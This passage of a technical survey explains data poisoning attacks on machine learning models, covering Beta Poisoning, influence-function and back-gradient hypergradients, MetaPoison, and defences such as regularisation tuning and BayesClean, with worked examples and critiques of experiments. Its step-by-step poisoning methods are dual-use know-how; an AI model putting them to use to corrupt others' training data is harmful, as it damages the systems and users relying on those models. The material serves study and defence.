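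$$P(x_p \mid y_t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_p - x_i\|^2}{h}\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are $m$ examples of the target class $y_t$ and $h$ sets how quickly their influence fades. The formula contains no trained parameters, so the attacker needs neither the victim's model nor its training set. Each poisoned point is also a weighted combination of a few real examples. On MNIST this leaves 15 numbers to optimise instead of 784 pixels.

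Cinà and colleagues compared this heuristic with gradient attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, using pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Beta Poisoning lowered test accuracy by about as much as the gradient attacks, and by more when the victim's regularisation was weak. When poison made up 20% of the training data, Beta Poisoning took 6 to 12 seconds. The gradient attacks took 40 to 168 seconds against SVMs, and between four minutes and almost five hours against logistic regression.

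This is good evidence that an attacker can seriously damage a linear classifier with little computation, but it does not show that the heuristic finds the best attack. In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, the most harmful position for a poisoned point is far from the densest region. Where Beta Poisoning did better, the gradient search probably stopped at a local maximum or its gains did not carry over to the test data, as with the statistical attack on regression. The training sets were also small, with 300 or 400 images.

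The heuristic's poisoned points are also recognisable because they cluster tightly near the mean of the wrong class. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, built four defences on this observation. One flags points unusually close to their neighbours, and another flags points too close to the other class's mean. At 20% poison, both identified every poisoned point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no false alarms.

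Gulciftci and Gursoy set the defences' distance thresholds to the values that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. The defences missed poison when the thresholds were too low and flagged clean data when they were too high. They did not test an attacker who spreads the poisoned points out to avoid detection. They also did not run the defences on poison from a gradient attack, so it remains unknown whether attacks that need more computation are harder to detect.

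### Avoiding the Hessian's inverse

For larger models, inverting the Hessian is the main computational burden. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and the work of inverting it grows as $p^3$. The linear classifier for ten digits has 7,840 weights, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, show how to avoid building the matrix. Computing the hypergradient requires only the vector $s = H^{-1} \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}$, found by solving the linear system $Hs = \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}$. The same $s$ works for every poisoned point, even though each point has its own $B$, so the system only has to be solved once for all of them.

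The solver only has to multiply the Hessian by vectors. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr} \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w + rv)\Big|_{r=0}$$

Automatic differentiation computes this Hessian-vector product in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without storing $H$.

The conjugate gradient method turns the linear system into a search for the minimum of

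$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^\top H s - s^\top \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}$$

When all the curvatures in $H$ are positive, this function has a single minimum, at the required $s$. Each iteration uses one Hessian-vector product and picks a direction that preserves the progress made along earlier directions. In exact arithmetic the method finishes within $p$ iterations, and it usually gives a good approximation much sooner. Lu and colleagues also solve systems of this kind in their attacks on neural networks.

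Each iteration passes through the whole training set, which is slow for large datasets. Koh and Liang therefore also use a stochastic method, which *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) identifies by its usual name, LiSSA. It repeats the update

$$s_j = v + (I - H_j)\, s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = v$$

where $v = \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}$ and $H_j$ is the Hessian for a single random example. If $H$ were the number 0.5 and $v$ were 1, the sequence would run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach the correct answer of 2. The loss must first be scaled so that the curvature does not exceed 1, or the sequence may diverge.

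### The connection to influence functions

Statisticians had developed the same mathematics for a different purpose. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. If the loss is an average over $n$ examples and example $z$ receives extra weight $\epsilon$, then

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_w L(z, w^*)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ approximates, without retraining, the effect of removing the example. If the attacker instead shifts weight from an example to a slightly altered copy, the formula becomes the implicit hypergradient. Koh and Liang state that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the attacks by Biggio and colleagues and by Mei and Zhu.

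They tested the attack on a network that distinguished photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. The victim kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only its top layer, on 1,800 images. The attacker could make only changes too small to alter an image's stored 8-bit values. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of these (57%), altering a single training image changed the prediction. Altering two training images per test image changed 77% of the predictions, and altering ten changed all but one.

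Each test image had its own attack and poisoned training set, so these figures do not mean that one altered photograph ruined the whole classifier. More importantly, the victim trained only the top layer, which is equivalent to logistic regression on the fixed network's features. The attacker had to differentiate through a deep network to find the pixel changes, but the inner problem was still convex. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method works when the victim trains the whole network.

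### What goes wrong when the victim trains a neural network

The derivation assumes that training ends at a stationary point, that the Hessian there is invertible, and that the poison determines which minimum the victim reaches. Neural networks can violate all three assumptions.

Developers often stop training early to save computation or prevent overfitting. The gradient is then nonzero, so the equation the attacker differentiates does not hold. If the victim retrains for longer, the parameters will change even if the poison stays the same.

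A very small network shows the trouble with the Hessian. Let the prediction be $abx$, with parameters $a$ and $b$, and let the only training example have input 1 and response 1. The loss is $(ab-1)^2$. At $a = b = 1$ the loss is zero and the Hessian is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix is singular (it has no inverse) because the loss is flat in the direction that increases one parameter and decreases the other. At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is also zero, but the Hessian is indefinite, with positive curvature in one direction and negative curvature in another, so the point is a saddle. When the Hessian is indefinite, the function that the conjugate gradient method is meant to minimise has no minimum.

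The same network has infinitely many minima, since every pair with $ab = 1$ fits perfectly. If poison changes the response to 1.1, the minima move to the curve $ab = 1.1$, and the starting parameters determine which minimum training reaches, so there is no single function $w^*(x_p)$ to differentiate. All the minima in this example give the same predictions, but in a large network two parameter settings can fit the training data equally well and disagree on new inputs.

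The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for some positive $\lambda$. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes the estimate. If the curvature in one direction is 0.001, its inverse is 1,000. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the inverse falls to about 91, so the estimated movement in that direction shrinks by a factor of 11.

Koh and Liang used this amount of damping on a network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. The predicted effects of removing training examples still correlated with the measured effects at 0.86. They measured the effects of removing only the 100 most influential examples, and retrained from the existing parameters rather than from random ones.

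### How well the estimates match retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated this kind of test on larger networks, after starting with a tiny network on the Iris flower data for which they could compute the exact Hessian. They ranked training examples by estimated and by measured influence, then compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With weight decay, a common form of regularisation, the correlation was 0.97. Without it the Hessian was singular, and even with damping the correlation fell to 0.508. Wider and deeper networks also gave worse estimates.

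For image classifiers, they took the test image with the highest loss and compared the rankings of its 40 most influential training images:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
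| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates generally get worse from the smallest network to the deepest. Weight decay helps on MNIST but not consistently on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from a single test image, so small differences mean little.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the measured effects were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one photograph, so the low correlations are not due only to errors in the estimates.

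Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Influence estimates describe a model that continues from its current parameters, while full retraining starts from random ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones.
- Training had not converged.
- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
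- The solver finds only an approximate solution to the linear system.

Starting parameters, damping and incomplete training caused most of the mismatch in every task studied. For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the solver were at least ten times smaller. Basu and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between retraining from existing parameters and retraining from scratch, so the importance of the starting point may depend on the network.

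Bae and colleagues conclude that influence estimates are fairly accurate approximations of something other than retraining, which they name the proximal Bregman response function. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes out its objective for a group of examples. For a single example $z$ it is

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f(x_i, w),\, f(x_i, w_s)\big) + \epsilon L(z, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_s\|^2$$

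where $w_s$ are the parameters at which training stopped and $f(x_i, w)$ is the network's output. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far an output has moved. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The objective changes the weight of $z$ while discouraging changes to the network's other predictions and to its parameters.

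At $\epsilon = 0$ the minimum is $w_s$ itself, so stationarity holds even if training stopped early. For common losses, the curvature there is a positive semidefinite matrix (the Gauss–Newton matrix) plus $\lambda I$, so it is always invertible. Implicit differentiation is therefore valid again, but the inner problem is no longer the victim's training problem. Bae and colleagues suggest that the estimates are still useful for poisoning. That seems most plausible if the victim briefly updates an existing model, and much less so if the victim trains a new network from random parameters.

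In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For test items that only the first model had learned, they checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores were among the removed sentences.

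The results depended heavily on the subject. For the 5.6-billion-token model, the best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both relevant entities. A standard keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other tests. Many sentences outside the removed set were still relevant, for example because they contained a related construction.

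Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed for each model size and tested only models that are small by current standards. They also ranked existing sentences, whereas a poisoning attacker has to predict how the trained model will respond to a change in an example's content.

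## Back-gradient optimisation: differentiating through a shortened training run

Implicit differentiation gives a reliable hypergradient only if training has converged. Muñoz-González and colleagues remove this requirement with back-gradient optimisation, which treats training as a fixed number $T$ of gradient steps and differentiates through them. $T$ can be much smaller than the number of steps needed for convergence. They present the result as the first attack to poison a deep network through all its layers, whereas Koh and Liang had trained only the top layer of their victim model.

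### Following the derivative through training

At each step of gradient descent, the poison affects the new weights $w_{t+1}$ in two ways. It appears in the gradient at this step, and it has already changed $w_t$ through the earlier steps. If $D_t$ stands for $\partial w_t / \partial x_p$, differentiating the update rule gives a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, D_t - \eta B_t, \qquad D_0 = 0$$

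$H_t$ and $B_t$ are the same second derivatives as in the implicit formula, but evaluated at $w_t$ instead of at a trained optimum. $D_0$ is zero because the starting weights don't depend on the poison. If training converges, so does $D_t$, and setting $D_{t+1} = D_t$ gives $D = -H^{-1}B$, which is the implicit formula. Unrolling therefore approaches the same answer without solving a linear system.

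The earlier regression example has clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a poisoned point $(x, -2)$. Its exact weight is $w(x) = (5-2x)/(5+x^2)$, so at $x = 1$ the weight is 0.5 and its derivative is −0.5. Suppose the attacker doesn't have this formula and simulates gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1. At $x = 1$ the gradient is $6w - 3$, so $H_t = 6$ and $B_t = 2w_t + 2$, and the two updates are

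$$w_{t+1} = 0.4\,w_t + 0.3, \qquad D_{t+1} = 0.4\,D_t - 0.1\,(2w_t + 2)$$

The attacker's objective is again $5(1-w)^2$, the error on the clean points.

| Training steps | Weight | $dw/dx$ | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.20 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.420 | −0.34 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.468 | −0.42 | 2.23 |
| Fully trained | 0.500 | −0.50 | 2.50 |

The error in the derivative after $t$ steps is $0.4^t(0.5 + 0.25t)$, which falls below 0.001 by the tenth step. The factor 0.4 is $1 - \eta H$, so how fast the error shrinks depends on the curvature $H$. Neural networks have many nearly flat directions. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the same step size would give a factor of 0.999, and the attacker would need about 2,300 steps to shrink an error tenfold.

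### When truncation misleads the attacker

The truncated hypergradient is exact for a victim who starts from the same weights and takes the same $T$ steps, and wrong only for a victim who trains for longer. In the table, it is too small but has the right sign from the first training step. The sign or direction matters more than the size because the attacker chooses the step size used to update the poison.

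Truncation can also give the hypergradient the wrong sign. At $x = -0.5$ the fully trained weight is 1.14, which is too high, and the exact hypergradient is −0.23, so the attacker should move the poison to the left. But after one training step the weight has only reached 0.6, so the model seems to predict too low and the hypergradient is +0.8. It is still positive after two steps and turns negative only after three. Some later attacks on deep image classifiers unroll very few steps, which puts them at greater risk of this error.

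### The backward pass

The recurrence for $D_t$ runs forwards along with training, but it requires the full matrix of derivatives, with one column for every feature of the poison. Reverse-mode differentiation avoids the matrix. The attacker first runs the $T$ training steps and computes $v_T = \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w_T)$. Starting from $g = 0$, the attacker then repeats two updates for $t = T-1, \ldots, 0$:

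$$g \leftarrow g - \eta B_t^\top v_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = (I - \eta H_t)\, v_{t+1}$$

The vector $v_t$ measures how much a small change in $w_t$ would alter the final validation loss, and the final value of $g$ is the hypergradient. Both updates need only matrix–vector products, so the attacker never builds either matrix. The procedure is ordinary backpropagation applied to training steps instead of layers.

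With three training steps in the example, $v_3$ is −5.32. The last step contributes 1.51 to the hypergradient, the middle one 0.55 and the first 0.17, which add up to the 2.23 in the table. Early steps contribute less because later training partly erases their effect.

### Reversing the updates, and the precision this loses

The backward pass needs the weights from every training step, starting with the most recent. Storing them all takes a lot of memory. For a network with 450,000 weights, 1,000 steps would fill 1.8 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead have the attacker keep only the final weights and recompute the earlier ones by running the training steps in reverse, an idea they credit to Domke (2012) and to Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015).

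Reversal loses precision because training usually brings different starting points closer together. In the example, each forward step multiplies any difference between two weights by 0.4, so each reversed step, $w_t = 2.5\,w_{t+1} - 0.75$, multiplies it by 2.5. Rounding errors grow at the same rate. A 32-bit number holds about seven digits, and 18 reversed steps magnify an error about 15 million times, which makes the recovered weight meaningless. With 64-bit numbers this happens after about 40 steps. The loss is worst in directions of high curvature, where training converges fastest and the final weights retain the least information about the starting point.

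Reversing the training steps also introduces an error unrelated to rounding. Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier weights, but the attacker is still trying to find those weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues' published algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. In the example, it would recover weights of 0.449, 0.418 and 0.369, when the true ones were 0.42, 0.30 and 0. The resulting hypergradient is 2.42 instead of 2.23. This happens to be closer to the fully trained value of 2.5, because the algorithm evaluates the derivatives at weights closer to the trained one. A smaller learning rate reduces the error.

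Gradient descent with momentum avoids this second error. It moves the weights by a running average of past gradients, called the velocity. An attacker who keeps the final velocity can subtract it to recover the previous weights and then compute the gradient there. Rounding errors still grow, and later attacks that simulate full-length training store checkpoints instead of reversing.

### Spam, ransomware and handwritten digits

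Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the attack on two security datasets. Spambase describes each email by 54 features that record whether particular words appear. The Ransomware dataset contains 530 samples of ransomware and 549 harmless programs. Its 400 features record actions such as changes to the file system.

The victims were a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, logistic regression, and Adaline, a linear classifier trained with squared error. The simulated training lasted 200 steps for the network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline, enough for stable hypergradients. Each victim trained on only 100 clean examples. The attacker had 400 more for validation and added up to 20 poisoned points, which began as copies of training examples with flipped labels.

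On Spambase, poison making up 15% of the training data raised the error of both linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the network's error to as much as 25%. On Ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. These results show that the method can poison a non-linear model trained by gradient descent, although the model was tiny and its training set small enough for each poisoned point to matter.

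They then attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images and $T = 60$. With less than 6% of images poisoned, the error rate almost doubled, a much larger increase than random label flips caused. Another attack aimed to make the classifier mistake 8s for 3s. It started from images of these two digits with their labels swapped. With less than 4% of images poisoned, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%. The error on 3s rose slightly, and the other digits were largely unaffected.

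### A weak result on a convolutional network

The method had been designed to make the last experiment possible. The target was a convolutional network, a standard architecture for images, with more than 450,000 weights, trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. The attacker added 10 poisoned images, about 1% of the data, and made two passes over them. Muñoz-González and colleagues repeated the test on five random splits of the data.

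The network's error rose only slightly, and they do not consider the increase significant. In the same setting, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%. They suggest that deep networks may be more resilient to very small amounts of poison.

A weak search is another possible explanation. The images optimised against the network looked the same as the originals, so the search had barely changed them. The paper attributes this to the shape of the network's decision boundary, by analogy with the tiny changes that can fool a trained classifier. But an inaccurate hypergradient or a poor local maximum could also leave the images almost unchanged, and the paper does not report $T$ for this test. The experiment shows that an attacker can compute a hypergradient through a whole deep network, but it does not show that following the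 hypergradient does much harm.

### Transfer between surrogates and victims

The same study was the first to test systematically whether poison made for one learning algorithm works against another. The attacker knew the training data but used one of the three classifiers as a surrogate for the others. Poison made for Adaline or logistic regression did about as much damage to the other linear classifier as to the surrogate. It did less, but still noticeable, damage to the 10-neuron network. Poison made for the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

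On MNIST, transfer failed in both directions. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and poison made for the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips did. The second result is unsurprising because the attack on the network had hardly changed the images.

A first-order calculation helps to explain these results. Let $g_s$ be the hypergradient for the surrogate and $g_v$ the one for the victim, both at the same poisoned point. If the attacker moves the point by a small step $\eta g_s$, the victim's validation loss changes by approximately

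$$\eta \, g_s^\top g_v$$

The step does harm only if the two hypergradients point in broadly similar directions, and it does more harm when the victim's hypergradient is large. Two linear classifiers trained on the same data tend to learn similar weights, so their hypergradients should also be similar. A neural network can bend its decision boundary around a poisoned point that would tilt a linear classifier's boundary. The pattern also fits earlier work, cited in *The Hammer and the Nut*, on surrogates and victims of similar complexity. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) study this question in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

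### Victims who adjust their regularisation

The attacks above assume that the victim's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, stay the same whatever the poison does. A victim who tunes the strength of regularisation may choose a different value once the data are poisoned. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, add this choice to the outer problem:

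$$\min_{\lambda} \max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \; L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, w) + \frac{e^\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ excludes the penalty, which appears separately. The exponential keeps the penalty positive for any $\lambda$. The victim tunes $\lambda$ on a small validation set known to be clean, and the attacker, as a worst case, has the same set. One backward pass gives both hypergradients, because the one for $\lambda$ only requires replacing $B_t$ with $e^\lambda w_t$. Each round updates the poison to raise the validation loss and $\lambda$ to lower it.

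This formula lets the attacker respond to the victim's choice of $\lambda$, but in practice the attacker must choose the poison before the victim tunes anything. When the problem is nonconvex, the order of these choices can change the answer. The algorithm updates both sides together, and we can expect it to find only a saddle point, where neither side gains from a small change.

The 2021 experiments covered logistic regression on three pairs of image classes, and the learned penalty grew with the share of poison in all three. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) added the absolute-value penalty and neural networks with two hidden layers. Its tasks were to distinguish 0s from 8s, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs. Each training set had 5,000 images, and the attacker replaced up to 1,750 of them (35%).

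These attacks were much larger than those of 2017. The attacker optimised 350 images at once, which for the digits meant 274,400 pixel values. The networks had 25,393 parameters for the digits and clothes and 198,785 for the colour photographs, and the simulated training lasted 700 or 800 steps. For the digits, the forward recurrence would have needed a matrix of about 7 billion entries. The reverse pass needs only the weights from each step. Even for the larger network, these fit in about 640 megabytes, so the attacker could store them instead of recomputing them by reversing the training steps.

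The results depended on how the victim chose the penalty:

- With no penalty, the error rose sharply as poison increased. The same happened to logistic regression when the victim had chosen the penalty by cross-validation on clean data.
- A large fixed penalty limited the damage, but the model was less accurate when there was no attack.
- A penalty tuned on the trusted set limited the damage without this loss of accuracy.

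The protective effect was greater for the networks than for logistic regression. When each layer had its own penalty, the penalties on the later layers grew faster at first. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take this as a sign that poison mainly affects those layers. The evidence is indirect, though, because a layer's penalty can also grow for reasons unrelated to its vulnerability.

A larger trusted set did not always help the victim. It also gave the attacker more validation data, which made the poison less likely to overfit. For logistic regression with a tuned penalty, a smaller set led to lower test error on the digits and clothes, but a larger set worked better on the photographs.

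In these experiments, the victim used the same learning rate and number of training steps as the attacker's simulation. The hypergradient therefore had no truncation error, and the results don't show how well the poison works when the victim trains for longer. The networks started from random weights, and the attacker drew new ones for every update so that the poison would not depend on a single starting point.

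### Stealthy poison for regression networks

A defender who finds poison may discard the whole training set, so an attacker may accept less damage in return for a lower risk of detection. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, give the attacker the objective

$$\alpha \, L_{\text{val}}(w^*) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p)$$

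where $R$ is the risk of detection and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (all stealth) to 1 (all damage). To measure the risk, they take the model trained on clean data and shift its predictions up and down by $\sigma$, the typical size of its errors. $R$ is the loss of the poisoned points under one shifted model multiplied by their loss under the other. For a single point at a distance $r$ from the clean model's prediction, this works out as

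$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

The risk is zero when a point is exactly one typical error ($\sigma$) from the clean prediction, where it can still pull the model away but looks like ordinary noise. The risk is $0.25\sigma^4$ at the prediction itself and $16\sigma^4$ at a distance of $3\sigma$.

The two parts of the objective can differ greatly in size, so they divide each by a reference value. Without this step, the best position for a poisoned point jumped from far outside the data to inside it as $\alpha$ decreased. Because the poison now enters the objective directly through $R$ as well as through the trained weights, the backward pass starts from the direct gradient instead of from zero. The attacker optimises both the features and the responses.

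They attacked linear regression on four datasets and neural networks on two of these, one on loan interest rates and one on heart disease. They believe this is the first study of optimised indiscriminate attacks on deep regression networks. The networks had two hidden layers, of 32 and 8 neurons, so they had only about 3,100 parameters for the loan data and 1,200 for the heart data. Training lasted 90 and 100 steps respectively, again the same for attacker and victim. Poison made up as much as 45% of the training data.

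Without a defence, higher values of $\alpha$ produced larger errors, and the attack harmed the networks more than linear regression. This is the opposite of the 2017 result on the convolutional network, but the two tests differ in almost everything, including the share of poisoned data and the size of the network. Neither is enough to say whether deep networks are easier to poison in general.

The attacker did not know which defence the victim would use. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three: TRIM, which keeps the points with the smallest errors; Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight; and SEVER, which removes points with unusual gradients. When the attack favoured stealth ($\alpha = 0.1$), most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence. On the loan data, the defences did worse for the network than for linear regression.

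This failure is partly due to how the experiments set up the defences. Defences that had to be told how many points to reject always removed 40% of the training set, however much of it was poisoned. If stealthy poison does little damage, removing so much clean data can easily reduce accuracy more than the poison does. A defender who knew the true share of poisoned points would lose less accuracy, but real defenders rarely know that share.

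### BayesClean

The same paper proposes a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need an estimate of how many points are poisoned. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \hat\beta^{-1} + x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

The first term is the noise estimated from the data, and the second is the uncertainty about the weights. BayesClean accepts points whose responses lie close to the predicted mean, flags those further away and rejects the most distant. The limits in the experiments were 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also removed the flagged points, so only the inner limit had any effect. Their printed inequality compares $|y|$ with $|\mu_* + c\,\sigma_*|$, which differs from the rule they describe in words when predictions are negative. The description in words is probably the intended rule.

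More poison usually causes larger errors, which increase the estimated noise and widen the band of accepted points. The defence therefore adapts to the data instead of rejecting a fixed share. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a poisoning rate of around 24%, even though it was told exactly how many there were, while BayesClean still filtered them out at 30%.

On the real datasets, BayesClean was competitive with other defences against small amounts of aggressive poison. It did better than most of them once poison exceeded about 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attack was stealthy. DUTI, a defence that uses a small trusted dataset, also did well except on Boston house prices. Although BayesClean's own model is linear, it gave the networks useful protection in many cases. However, some networks performed worse with the defences than with no defence.

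A limit of half a standard deviation is very strict. If the errors are normally distributed and the noise estimate is accurate, only about 38% of clean points fall within it. The limit also excludes points one typical error away, which the stealth objective favours, at least until poison has inflated the noise estimate. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could aim for points within the limit, but the experiments did not include such an attacker.

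## MetaPoison and Witches' Brew: cheap approximations for deep image classifiers

Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through the training of a whole convolutional network, but their poison barely raised its error. Two attacks from 2020 poisoned deeper networks with much cruder approximations of training. MetaPoison differentiates through only two training steps at a time, and Witches' Brew uses only the gradients at one set of trained weights. Both are targeted attacks that usually aim to change the prediction for a single image, which is much easier than lowering overall accuracy.

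### Why a single target tolerates a crude approximation

A deep classifier has so many parameters that a small change to them can flip its prediction for one image and leave other predictions almost unaffected. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how small this change can be. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and computed the gradient $g_t$ of the loss for a target image $x_t$ paired with the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$. They then looked for the shortest single step along this gradient that produced the attacker's label:

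$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta\, g_t) = y_{\text{adv}}\}$$

Here $w_c$ are the clean weights and $f$ is the predicted label. The reported averages lie between 0.085 and 0.137. Image classifiers often start training with a learning rate of 0.1, so one ordinary step on the mislabelled target alone would often be enough. The attacker can't insert the mislabelled target, and clean images dilute the poison's effect in every batch. But the victim takes thousands of steps, so small changes toward the attacker's goal can add up.

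Many different final weights would satisfy this attacker, so the simulated training doesn't have to predict the victim's weights accurately. The poison can also fall well short of optimal and still flip the prediction. An indiscriminate attacker has less room for error, because the poison must make the model misclassify many images while most of the training data pulls it towards the right answers.

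Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried their *MetaPoison* attack on both kinds of goal. When they replaced the single target with random batches of held-out images, the poison raised the error by only a few percentage points. They suggest that the larger set of images places too many constraints on the poison.

### How MetaPoison works

MetaPoison is a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and look almost unchanged. To have a bird classified as a dog, for example, the attacker slightly alters pictures of dogs. Each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attacker may also apply a slight, bounded colour shift across the image.

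The attacker trains 24 surrogate networks from random weights and staggers them, so that one has just started training while another has trained for 23 epochs (passes through the data). Each update to the poison then goes as follows:

1. Copy each surrogate's weights and take two training steps on the clean and poisoned data together.
2. Compute the loss for the target with the attacker's label at the resulting weights, and average this loss over the surrogates.
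3. Differentiate the average through the two steps to get the hypergradient.
4. Update the poisoned images and project them back into the allowed range.
5. Discard the copies and train the original surrogates on clean data for another epoch. Any surrogate that reaches the end of its schedule restarts from new random weights.

Written as plain gradient descent, the update for $M$ surrogates is

$$X_p \leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\Big(X_p - \beta\, \nabla_{X_p} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\tilde w_m\big)\Big)$$

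where $\tilde w_m$ are the weights of surrogate $m$ after the two steps, $\beta$ is the step size and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss for the target with the attacker's label.

The two steps replace the full unrolled gradient. The earlier regression example shows why the starting weights matter when the simulation is this short. With the poison at $x = -0.5$, simulated training from a weight of 0 gave a hypergradient with the wrong sign for the first two steps. If the attacker starts from the clean weight of 1, a single step gives −0.075, which has the right sign but is smaller in magnitude than the exact value of −0.23. MetaPoison gets a similar advantage from using surrogates that have already trained for a while.

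The staggering corrects a different error, which Huang and colleagues found when they made poison with one surrogate. The poison overfitted to that network at that epoch and failed to steer newly initialised networks. A victim trains on the poison from start to finish, so the attacker averages over surrogates from every stage of training. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's random seed, so restarting the surrogates helps by exposing the poison to more starting weights.

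### Which parts of MetaPoison matter

Huang and colleagues tested these choices separately. Poison made with one surrogate was ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates before levelling off at around 24. Across 100 victim training runs, poison made with restarted surrogates succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 51% when each surrogate kept its original starting weights.

One unrolled step produced worse poison than two or more. Two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. Huang and colleagues justify the short simulation partly by citing an earlier proof that, under certain conditions, the truncation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. But this doesn't explain why two steps are enough, because the error shrinks very slowly in directions where a neural network's loss is nearly flat. They also argue that long simulations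 overfit to one random training run, although their test shows no such harm up to twelve steps.

A better explanation is that the hypergradient has to give a useful direction but needn't predict the outcome. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used a loss that falls below zero when the network assigns the attacker's label. While they optimised the poison, the surrogates' average loss fell from about 9 and levelled off at about 4, so the simulation, taken literally, predicted that the attack would fail. Victims trained on the poison nevertheless misclassified the target, because the poison's small effects accumulated over a full training run. The poison also kept getting more effective for up to 200 updates, long after the surrogates' loss had stopped falling.

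### What MetaPoison achieved

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Huang and colleagues made a separate set of poisoned images for each of 10 target images and trained six victim networks from random weights on each poisoned dataset. They counted an attack as successful only if the victim gave the target the attacker's chosen label. With 1% of the 50,000 training images poisoned, the success rate was between 40% and 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. It was 72% for dogs and birds with ResNet20, a 20-layer network. Feature collision, an older method that makes poisoned images resemble the target in a network's internal features, never succeeded in this setting.

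Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one GPU. For the main results, however, Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisoned images together and then took subsets of the required size, so each attack may have taken more than six GPU-hours. In a separate test, 500 images taken from a larger set in this way worked better than 500 optimised as a group.

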